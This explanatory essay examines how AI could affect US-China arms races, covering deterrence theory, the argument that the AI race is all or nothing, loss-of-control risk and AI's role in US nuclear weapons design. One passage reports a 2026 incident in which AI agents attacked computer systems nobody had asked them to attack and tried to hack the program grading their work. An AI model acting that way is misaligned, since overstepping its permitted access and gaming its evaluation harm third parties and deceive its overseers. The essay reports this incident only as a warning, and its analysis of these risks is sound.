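# How AI affects arms races and the perceived stakes of great power competition

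## What arms races are and how AI could affect them

An arms race is a competition in which two or more rivals build up military power unusually fast in response to each other. A state that arms quickly for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as pleasing a shipbuilding lobby, is not in an arms race, and neither are two rivals that keep spending at their usual rate. The best-known arms races were between great powers, the few states so strong that every other state has to plan around them. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

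Artificial intelligence (AI) could affect such rivalries by speeding up the making of weapons and by convincing leaders that whoever falls behind loses everything. The United States and China are the main case because no other country is close to them in AI. Segal (2026) calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance and China had 15 percent. Analysts disagree about whether their competition is already an arms race.

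### The security dilemma

Two states can get into an arms race even if neither wants a war. The usual explanation starts with the absence of a world government. Because nobody can enforce a promise between states, each has to look after its own safety, and much of what makes one state safer makes its rival less safe. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Suppose one state builds missiles purely to protect itself. Its rival can see the missiles but not the motive, so it builds missiles too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid, and builds more. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, states with "fundamentally compatible goals" can still end up at war.

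In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed that a cooperative policy can benefit everyone if others cooperate but bring disaster if they do not. He used the prisoner's dilemma to work out when states will take that risk. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Cooperation becomes more likely when betrayal does the victim little harm and brings the betrayer little gain. It also becomes more likely when mutual cooperation brings large benefits, when mutual hostility does great harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. A belief that second place means ruin makes cooperation less likely because it makes the potential harm from being betrayed look unlimited.

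Jervis also asked whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which political scientists call the offense-defense balance, and whether a state can tell its rival's offensive weapons from defensive ones. If attackers have the advantage and states can't tell the weapons apart, even a peaceful state has reason to arm and perhaps to strike early. A state can protect itself without frightening anyone if defenders have the advantage and defensive weapons are recognizable.

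AI seems hard to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who want to repair them and to people who want to break in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could improve cybersecurity but could also threaten the systems through which a government commands its forces. Some scholars distrust offense-defense theory as a whole, arguing that most weapons serve both purposes and that leaders of the same period often disagree about whether offense or defense has the advantage.

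Racing can sometimes make sense, even for a state that only wants to be safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that it can be the best available option when attackers have the advantage, when a declining state faces a rising one, or when new technology makes the weapons in which a state was ahead obsolete. AI could plausibly produce any of these conditions, so the case for racing should be judged on its merits.

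### The second strike

Nuclear weapons changed what it means to be ahead in an arms race, because a state can deter even a much larger rival if it has a secure second strike. This is a nuclear force that would survive a surprise attack well enough to retaliate.

The idea took shape in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the United States sped up its bomber and missile programs. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay published by the research organization RAND, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that this response was misdirected, because weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground don't deter anyone. One journalist had claimed that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would probably never reach their targets. Even if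 they were kept at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to withstand a bomb that left its crater just short of them, he put each bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it at about one in a million.

According to Wohlstetter, a retaliatory force fails unless it can do six things: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defenses, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation.

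Cost also mattered. In the 1960s Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general, spent most of a year studying ways to limit the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, from missile defenses to fallout shelters. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study concluded that an attacker could overwhelm any such system by enlarging its attack, for less than the system cost. US policy then put more weight on a secure second strike and less on limiting damage. The stability that followed was grim, since it depended on neither country being able to protect its cities if it started a war. Much of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons is that AI could keep a retaliatory force from clearing one of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

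### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Three terms for advanced AI are common in this debate, and writers use them loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI of any form whose effects on the economy and society rival those of the Industrial Revolution.

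Authors set the boundaries of AGI differently. Rendall and colleagues set the bar at the most competent humans. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a RAND research program, describe AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks", which is broad enough to include superintelligence. They also call the threshold unknown and perhaps unknowable. Two governments that believe they are racing to AGI may therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. The term "transformative AI" avoids that problem because it refers to effects, but nobody can be sure that a system is transformative until those effects arrive.

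All three terms rest on the idea of self-improvement. AI systems can help with the research that produces better AI systems, which can then help more. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could spread from software to the design of AI chips and then to the capacity to manufacture them. If each round came faster than the one before, it would lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers. Segal is more cautious, writing that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, but that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress and some researchers doubt it will come at all.

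### Means and ends

AI may change the means of competition, meaning how fast states invent, build and field weapons, though these three steps need not speed up together. The boldest forecasts are about invention. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it. Building and fielding are harder to speed up. Sceptics point out that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production, and then soldiers have to learn to use it. Cyberweapons need almost none of that, so the effect should show up in software first.

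Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would push armies to automate more of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide. In a crisis, if each side expects the other's machines to react within minutes, waiting for better information becomes harder to justify.

AI may also change what leaders think they stand to gain or lose from competition. Most military rivalries have graded stakes, meaning that the side that comes second still keeps much of what it values, as a country with the second-best air force still has an air force. Stakes are binary when leaders believe they will either win everything or lose everything. Leaders may come to believe this about superintelligence because some writers expect the first state to reach it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones.

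AI could speed up weapons development without raising the perceived stakes of a rivalry, or the reverse. It could halve the time it takes to develop a missile and leave the rivalry otherwise unchanged. Or it could contribute very little to actual weapons for ten years while leaders on both sides come to believe that the next breakthrough decides everything. The two effects also need different remedies, because limits on particular weapons and rules for handling crises address faster weapons development but do little about a leader who thinks that national survival depends on being first.

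Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Two of them, that a state might lose the race and that the race might start a war, were also feared in older arms races. The third, which is new, is that people might lose control of the technology and be unable to correct or stop an AI system acting against their interests. In that case the country that came first would have gained nothing, so a leader who considers only whether their own country or a rival wins is overlooking a third possible outcome.

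### Actual and perceived stakes

Leaders' beliefs about how far ahead a rival is, and how much that lead is worth, affect their decisions even when those beliefs are wrong. In the late 1950s, American fears of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor contributed to heavy spending on weapons, though no such gap existed. Before 1914, European strategists planned for war on the belief that attackers had the advantage, but trench warfare proved them wrong.

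Secrecy makes such errors likely even among experts. Wohlstetter gives the example of Patrick Blackett, a Nobel-winning physicist with wartime experience of military research. In 1956, Blackett wrote that it was fairly safe to ignore the possibility of a secret invention that changed the military situation. A few pages later, he dismissed as unlikely a true report that the Americans could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile.

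Rivals have more room to misjudge who is ahead in AI than they did in naval power in 1910, when an observer could count hulls in a dockyard. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are hard to count in this way, and that existing tests of them are imprecise and often measure the wrong things. Each side may therefore reach its own conclusion about who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing toward superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if the belief in a race takes hold. They also describe the opposite error, in which officials dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. These officials are less likely to attack a rival over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

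As of December 2026, for example, American companies offer the most capable public models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on an index that scores models from different years on one scale. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, the highest of any open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). An American model had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that open models became able to do tasks of eight to twelve hours about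 four months after closed ones. On hacking, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, and its December assessment, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found the gap broadly unchanged.

Other sources give different pictures of the gap between Chinese and American models. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the Chinese model had outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of US export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.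 The best summary seems to be a lag of about three to four months in general ability and a longer one in hacking. But these figures cover models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which are the ones a worried government would most want to know about.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers study how AI could affect arms races by observing weapons programs, analyzing whether AI could find and destroy nuclear forces, building mathematical models of races, gathering statistics on past ones, and examining single historical cases. They also use wargames, surveys, and the record of what governments and companies say and do. Each kind of evidence has limits. Weapons programs show what today's AI contributes, which may be a poor guide to superintelligence. Historical cases and statistics record real decisions,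 but those decisions concerned older weapons such as battleships and missiles. Models and wargames can include a superintelligent machine, but only one that behaves as their designers assume.

None of this evidence is direct, because no past arms race involved a technology that could improve itself by helping to design its successor. If two rivals both double their capability every year and one runs three months behind, the leader is always about 19 percent ahead. But if greater capability also speeds up improvement, the same three-month head start can turn into a lead that keeps widening. It is uncertain whether this would happen, since a rival might steal or copy the advances, and shortages of chips or electricity might slow the leader down.

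Governments funded and directed much of the research behind nuclear weapons, whereas AI development relies heavily on private investment. Segal reports that US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on nondefense AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The people who know most about the strength of a country's AI may work for a company, so a theory about how states assess each other has to allow for governments that are unsure of their own position.

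Forecasts of unfamiliar weapons deserve some suspicion. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed early estimates of the cost, performance and delivery dates of missiles and aircraft. They found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic, and the errors were worst for the weapons people knew least about. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

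## The argument that the AI race is all or nothing

The argument that the AI race is all or nothing is a chain of five claims: AI speeds up AI research, this makes a lead of a few months grow, the lead turns into military and economic power, that power works even against a rival with nuclear weapons, and the result is permanent. Anyone who accepts all five has good reason to think that second place means ruin, but those who reject even one will usually conclude that the loser keeps something, though perhaps not much.

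The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument much of its vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let one project achieve complete world domination, and thought that the chance of such a lead depended heavily on how fast AI went from human level to superintelligence. If this took days or weeks, two projects would probably not do it at the same time, so the leader would have no equal. If it took decades, several projects could advance side by side. Later writers applied the argument to the United States and China, but they disagree about several of its steps.

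### From faster research to a growing lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which in theory would match the labor of a million researchers. They assume an overall speedup of only tenfold, but even that would fit ten years of AI development into one.

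There is now some evidence that this first step has begun. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. But he describes a process that is only starting, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues describe research done entirely without people.

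If research did run ten times faster, a three-month head start would amount to thirty months of progress at the old pace. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. A rival on the same path would still reach the same point three months later, unless the leader used those months to stop it or had some advantage that kept growing.

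Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, suggests that advantage could be computing power. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds more ways to improve its models, and those models then help design their successors. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from limits on its Chinese competitors, thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models.

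An economic model from RAND partly supports the claim that a lead in AI would grow. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economies thousands of times, tracking the gaps in their AI quality, adoption and hardware. In some runs the follower caught up, because technology spread or because the leader could not invest quickly enough. In others, even a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance but wasn't necessary, because widespread use could generate data that improved the AI, and profits could pay for more hardware. So the later steps of the argument could hold even if AI never speeds up its own development much. The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it, and Sytsma presents the results as possible patterns under idealized conditions,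 not as forecasts.

### From a lead to power over a rival

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a technological lead wins wars is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would make decades of military progress in that time. Robots would also build robot factories, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year, giving it a larger arsenal as well as a better one.

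The Gulf War analogy is not enough to support Aschenbrenner's claim that the race is all or nothing. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition was fighting to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. A country can be overwhelmed on the battlefield without losing everything if it can retreat and keep its government.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that Aschenbrenner treats as one. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts, but their nuclear weapons would still protect them from destruction. An AI-designed cyberweapon that disabled a country's infrastructure might provide this level of advantage. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome nuclear deterrence and so decide its rivals' fate. Only the strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence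 could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, while Hendrycks and colleagues say only that some weapons might undermine those forces.

Amodei warns that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticizes this passage. *2028* adds that a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks, which is more plausible for software than for drones.

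### Permanence

Lock-in is an outcome that cannot be reversed. Without it, even a crushing defeat might mean only a few bad decades. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could lock in a dictatorship by removing the threats that have ended past ones. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police officers who might refuse orders, join a coup or side with a popular revolt. A ruler with an obedient robotic police force, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection would face none of these threats. If that ruler also had a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign army could intervene.

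Hendrycks and colleagues are less definite, writing that the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. In its paper, Anthropic rejects the idea of a final victory. It warns that the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line, and it describes an ongoing contest for advantage instead. Anthropic still wants a large American lead, so wanting one doesn't require believing that the stakes are binary.

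Because the argument has five steps, moderate doubt about each one adds up. A reader who gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, would give all five together about a one-in-three chance. That is too low to treat the conclusion as settled, but a one-in-three chance of permanent subjugation would still justify a great deal of effort to avoid it.

### Three questions in one

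People who talk about winning or losing the AI race often treat three questions as one: which state wins, whether humans keep control of AI, and whether the outcome is permanent. The answer to one need not determine the answers to the others. The United States won the race to build an atomic bomb but lost its monopoly four years later. An AI system could escape human control before any state had won. Two governments could also share power in an arrangement that nobody could later undo.

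The risk of losing control of AI can be a reason not to race, since a country that loses control of its AI gains nothing by coming first. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race makes losing control more likely because AGI can be developed faster without regard for safety. Competitors have less time for safety research, keep more secrets and find it harder to work together. Even responsible governments will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may decide for everybody.

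Amodei's fear of losing control comes partly from a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the whole internet. He thinks every leading developer should act as if the incident had been its own.

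Aschenbrenner agrees that the danger is serious but draws the opposite conclusion. A country with a two-year lead can stop for six months to make its AI safer and still be ahead, whereas a country with a two-month lead would fall behind. On this view, being careful requires getting far ahead first. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China letting the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and would have to use its lead to make AI safer when the time came. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator in the United States.

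Amodei's position combines both concerns. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. A lead of three to four months, which the comparisons of released models suggest, would allow only a fraction of that time, while the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for would be enough. This helps explain why a company that wants to slow AI down also wants to widen the gap with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

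### How much risk a race is worth

Whether racing is worth the risk depends heavily on the value of second place, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent but adds a risk *r* of a catastrophe, such as loss of control, that leaves everyone with nothing. Winning is worth 1, the catastrophe is worth 0, and losing to the rival is worth *L*. Holding back is then worth 0.5 + 0.5*L* on average, and racing is worth (1 − *r*)(0.7 + 0.3*L*).

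If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, *L* is 0. Holding back is then worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.7(1 − *r*), so racing is better if the added risk is below about 29 percent. If the loser keeps more than half of what it values, say *L* is 0.6, holding back is worth 0.8 and racing is worth 0.88(1 − *r*), so racing is better only if the added risk is below about 9 percent.

| Value of losing to the rival (*L*) | Highest added risk at which racing pays |
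|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than the catastrophe) | 55% |
| 0 (as bad as the catastrophe) | 29% |
| 0.3 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war, and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. They compare this with the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Taken literally, "Better dead than Red" belongs in the top row of the table, where an official would accept worse than even odds of survival.

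They also think that a full-speed intelligence recursion would make losing control "highly likely". If they are right, the risk is above 29 percent, and even a leader who considers defeat as bad as extinction would do better not to race this way. But Rose Hadshar, in a 2023 review that Rendall and colleagues quote, found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

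The acceptable risk also depends on what the rival does. If the rival responds by racing too, the country's chance of winning might fall back to 50 percent while the added risk remained, and racing would not be worth any added risk. But if the rival will race regardless, holding back might leave the country with a 30 percent chance of winning, which racing would restore to 50 percent. The acceptable risk then rises from 29 to 40 percent with binary stakes, but only from 9 to 10 percent with *L* at 0.6. Fear of a racing rival therefore increases the acceptable risk mainly for leaders who already believe that losing means ruin.

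A supporter of racing can object that a careless rival might cause the catastrophe itself. Amodei makes a similar point when he warns that Chinese projects would run alignment risks (risks from AI that pursues the wrong goals) that American companies are carefully preventing. The objection is fair, and it lowers the value of losing. If losing to a careful rival would be worth 0.6, but the actual rival has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, then losing is worth 0.3 and the acceptable risk doubles from 9 to 18 percent. But the rival's carelessness is a reason to help it become more careful as well as to beat it.

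The same distinction affects whether countries are tempted to use force. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a country that falls behind has little reason to attack if AI brings gradual benefits, since a war would harm it more than coming second. If the benefits are sudden and decisive, it may feel it has to strike while it still can.

### Theft and imitation

Technological leads usually shrink as rivals copy the leader. According to an OpenAI paper on international security, the way capabilities spread is one of the most important features of AI, because it determines how fast an advantage erodes. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so poorly protected that China could easily steal their most important methods. He thought China could even steal a finished model and start its own intelligence explosion, moving faster than the United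 States if it were willing to take less care.

Companies can also copy a stronger model without breaking into anything, by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic believes that distillation and loopholes in export controls have kept Chinese laboratories close behind. In written testimony for a US House committee, Kyle Chan agreed that distillation was a serious problem, but said that it could improve a model only so much and that Chinese laboratories had made genuine innovations. If Chan is right, a crackdown on copying would produce a smaller lead than Anthropic hopes.

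People who believe in a decisive lead have two good replies. First, stealing a model doesn't give the thief the data centers needed to run it. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have access to about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Second, stolen technology would go out of date quickly in an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a model stolen two months ago would be as far behind as a 20-month-old model is now. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower that acted early could often delay or prevent a lead built on investment and widespread use, but a lead built on an intelligence explosion was generally hard to stop once under way.

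So theft and imitation are a stronger objection to permanent dominance than to brief dominance. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let other actors build superintelligence on widely available hardware. To stay dominant, a state with a temporary lead would have to use it to stop them, by force or by agreement. Many governments might hesitate to do that even if they could.

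### A lead in models and a lead in power

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues that "who leads in AI?" is several questions. One country might have the best model while another uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. To decide whether a lead is dangerous, he wants to know what it lets one side do to the other, whether it would survive countermeasures, and how long it would last. A country with a high-scoring model still needs minerals, components, factories and trained units to use drones. Paul Triolo makes a related complaint in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a fear that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

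CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, tries to specify them. It assumes that AGI either exists or is about to, and proposes five mechanisms through which it could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
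- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

A state can also lose power through these mechanisms. A country that automated its economy faster than its political system could cope with might become richer but less stable. For this reason, CNAS recommends programs to cushion the effects of AGI on American society, treating social cohesion as part of national strength.

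None of the mechanisms works automatically. According to CNAS, AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives before it produced wealth or influence. Sometimes it might produce neither. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if the United States could survive coming second.

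If conversion matters this much, the country that adopts AI best could gain more than the country that invents it. China seems to be prioritizing adoption. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more focused on efficient models, widespread use and AI in the physical world than on reaching AGI, partly because China has less computing power and capital. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that a panel of experts also cautioned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could make up for weaker models, but still considers model intelligence the most important part of the competition.

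Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence removes the obstacles, because a billion automated engineers could design the factories and robots could build them. He admits that many frictions could slow this down, but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require anything godlike. The two sides are partly talking about different technologies. CNAS is describing AGI, which performs at a human level, and the usual limits on how quickly a country can use a new technology apply to it fairly well. Aschenbrenner is describing the superintelligence that comes after it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AI would stay near human level. Factories, alliances and competent institutions will affect the outcome a lot if that period lasts ten years, but may not have time to if it lasts six months.

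Bauschard raises a harder problem for Aschenbrenner's answer. He argues that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh differences in manufacturing, energy and alliances, there is little reason to assume that the United States will still control it, because the features that would make a lead decisive also make the AI harder to control. He accuses Amodei of ignoring this when writing about China, which is not quite fair, since Amodei mentions the risk of misaligned AI in the passage Bauschard quotes. Amodei's broader reply is that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, so a powerful system need not be uncontrollable.

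### Sharing power

The race would also stop being all or nothing if the rivals could agree to share the benefits of AI. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to want one would also see how much they could gain by breaking it, and would fear that the other side was about to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a state that expects to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later. Hendrycks and colleagues share his doubts about treaties that nobody can verify, but they want a world with several AI powers, in which the threat of sabotage keeps any one country from trying to win outright and dominate the rest.

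Some cooperation requires less trust. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to give away methods for keeping AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

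## Observations of AI in weapons development

A weapons program goes through research, design, testing, production and fielding, when military units receive the weapon and learn to use it. By late 2026, AI had helped speed up design in at least one American program. There is much less evidence that it has sped up testing, production or fielding, which a weapon must go through before it is of any use.

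Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes audits of its weapons programs. China publishes nothing comparable. Its military procurement notices and research papers show what its armed forces want from AI, but seldom how long a program took or whether the result worked. Any comparison of how fast the two countries are developing these weapons is therefore partly guesswork.

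### Research and design

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the main US government program for using AI in science. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, leads it. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the program aims to double scientific productivity within a decade and that its head, Darío Gil, rejects reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, puts the cost at $5 billion. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, will lead 13 of the projects.

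The US Department of Energy has published 26 challenges for the Genesis Mission. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven focus on nuclear weapons and national security. One is to digitize eight decades of test records, some handwritten, so that AI can search them. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, told the magazine that he expects the archive to contain things nobody has noticed. But he regards AI in weapons work as the next step in a long history of computing, not a giant leap.

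The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear warheads, asked companies to submit ideas by January 2026 on "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". In July, NNSA announced two new supercomputers for Los Alamos.

The mission's first finished product is Aires Tide, an 11-foot vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several versions in five months, between October 2025 and March 2026, which would normally take about two years. AI tools helped them arrange the components and make the vehicle more resistant to heat and stress, and they 3D-printed the body in less than six days. NNSA head Williams (2026)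 adds in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the AI was a commercial model, which the laboratories can run on classified computers with no outside connection.

NNSA (2026) claims that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Sandia's dates imply that it was just under five times faster. The two figures may measure different things, but both come from organizations that built the vehicle and have an interest in its success. It is unclear how much of the gain came from AI, because 3D printing alone saved a lot of time. The Genesis Mission probably deserves less credit than NNSA gives it, since by Sandia's dates the work began a month before the mission existed.

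### Testing

In May 2026, researchers dropped Aires Tide twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. At least one test used a half-size version released from a balloon. Such a drop is much gentler than the flight of a real warhead, which leaves the atmosphere and reenters it at many times the speed of sound. Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator and does not plan to put it into production.

Weapons programs still depend on physical tests. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a test for the W93, the first new American nuclear weapon under development in more than 30 years. To help design its nonnuclear parts, engineers flew a research rocket and collected the vibration data they needed to improve their computer models. A simulation can replace some tests only after other tests have shown it is accurate.

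Test facilities are also crowded. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes backlogs of experiments and proposes AI that would schedule them, steer them while they run and get more information from each one. The department has not yet shown that these goals are achievable. Elsewhere in the military, even older digital methods are rare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, questioned 72 major weapons programs for its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, and few reported testing a fully digital prototype of the whole weapon.

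### Production

Production is the slowest part of the nuclear program. NNSA is overseeing more than $30 billion of major construction projects. Between a 2023 assessment and June 2025, their combined cost overruns grew from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion and their combined delays from 9 years to 30, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). The causes were problems with management, suppliers and the price of materials.

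One of the projects is a plant in South Carolina for making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* puts its expected completion in September 2035 and its cost at over $22 billion, more than four times the reported cost of the Genesis Mission. Work at Los Alamos, which also makes pits, fell behind partly because of trouble buying the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material. Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec* that the US energy secretary told Congress in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. The goal is 80 pits a year by 2030.

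The W93 needs new pits too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog Finds Issues with Program Management of Nuclear Warheads* puts the start of development engineering in October 2026, the start of production in the mid-2030s, and the cost at $20.9 billion to $24.8 billion. Aires Tide took 19 months less than usual, but if the W93 program saved as much time, production would still be about seven years away.

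AI might help more with production than these delays suggest, because some of the lost time is spent on paperwork. The Department of Energy calls the handoff from the laboratories that design weapons to the plants that make them "slow and inefficient", and wants to use AI to connect the two. It also hopes AI will cut the time spent on planning and safety documents by more than half, though faster paperwork won't help much if the plant is unfinished.

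### Procurement, fielding and training

Conventional weapons also take a long time to deliver. The US Department of Defense plans to spend over $2.4 trillion on its most expensive weapon programs, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 104 of them. The average time to deliver a usable weapon has risen to more than 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise further because several programs have postponed important milestones without changing their delivery dates.

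The department's faster procedure is supposed to take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that entered it relied on immature technology, and some have ended without producing anything soldiers could use. AI could make this problem worse if it produces many promising but untested designs, because officials may then start even more programs too early.

Finished hardware can also fail to be useful. The US Army has spent eight years and three efforts on augmented-reality headgear for close combat, and GAO found that it had still not delivered an operational capability. Armies have to reorganize units, retrain people and write new doctrine before they can use a new weapon effectively. The Pentagon promises more speed in its January 2026 AI strategy, but this is only a statement of intent.

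Small drones in Ukraine are the best example of fast weapons development. Ukrainian factories make them in the millions, and units at the front change their software and tactics within weeks as Russian jamming improves. War makes this possible because the enemy tests every new design immediately, and because soldiers will use a cheap drone even if it fails one time in three, a rate nobody would accept in a nuclear warhead.

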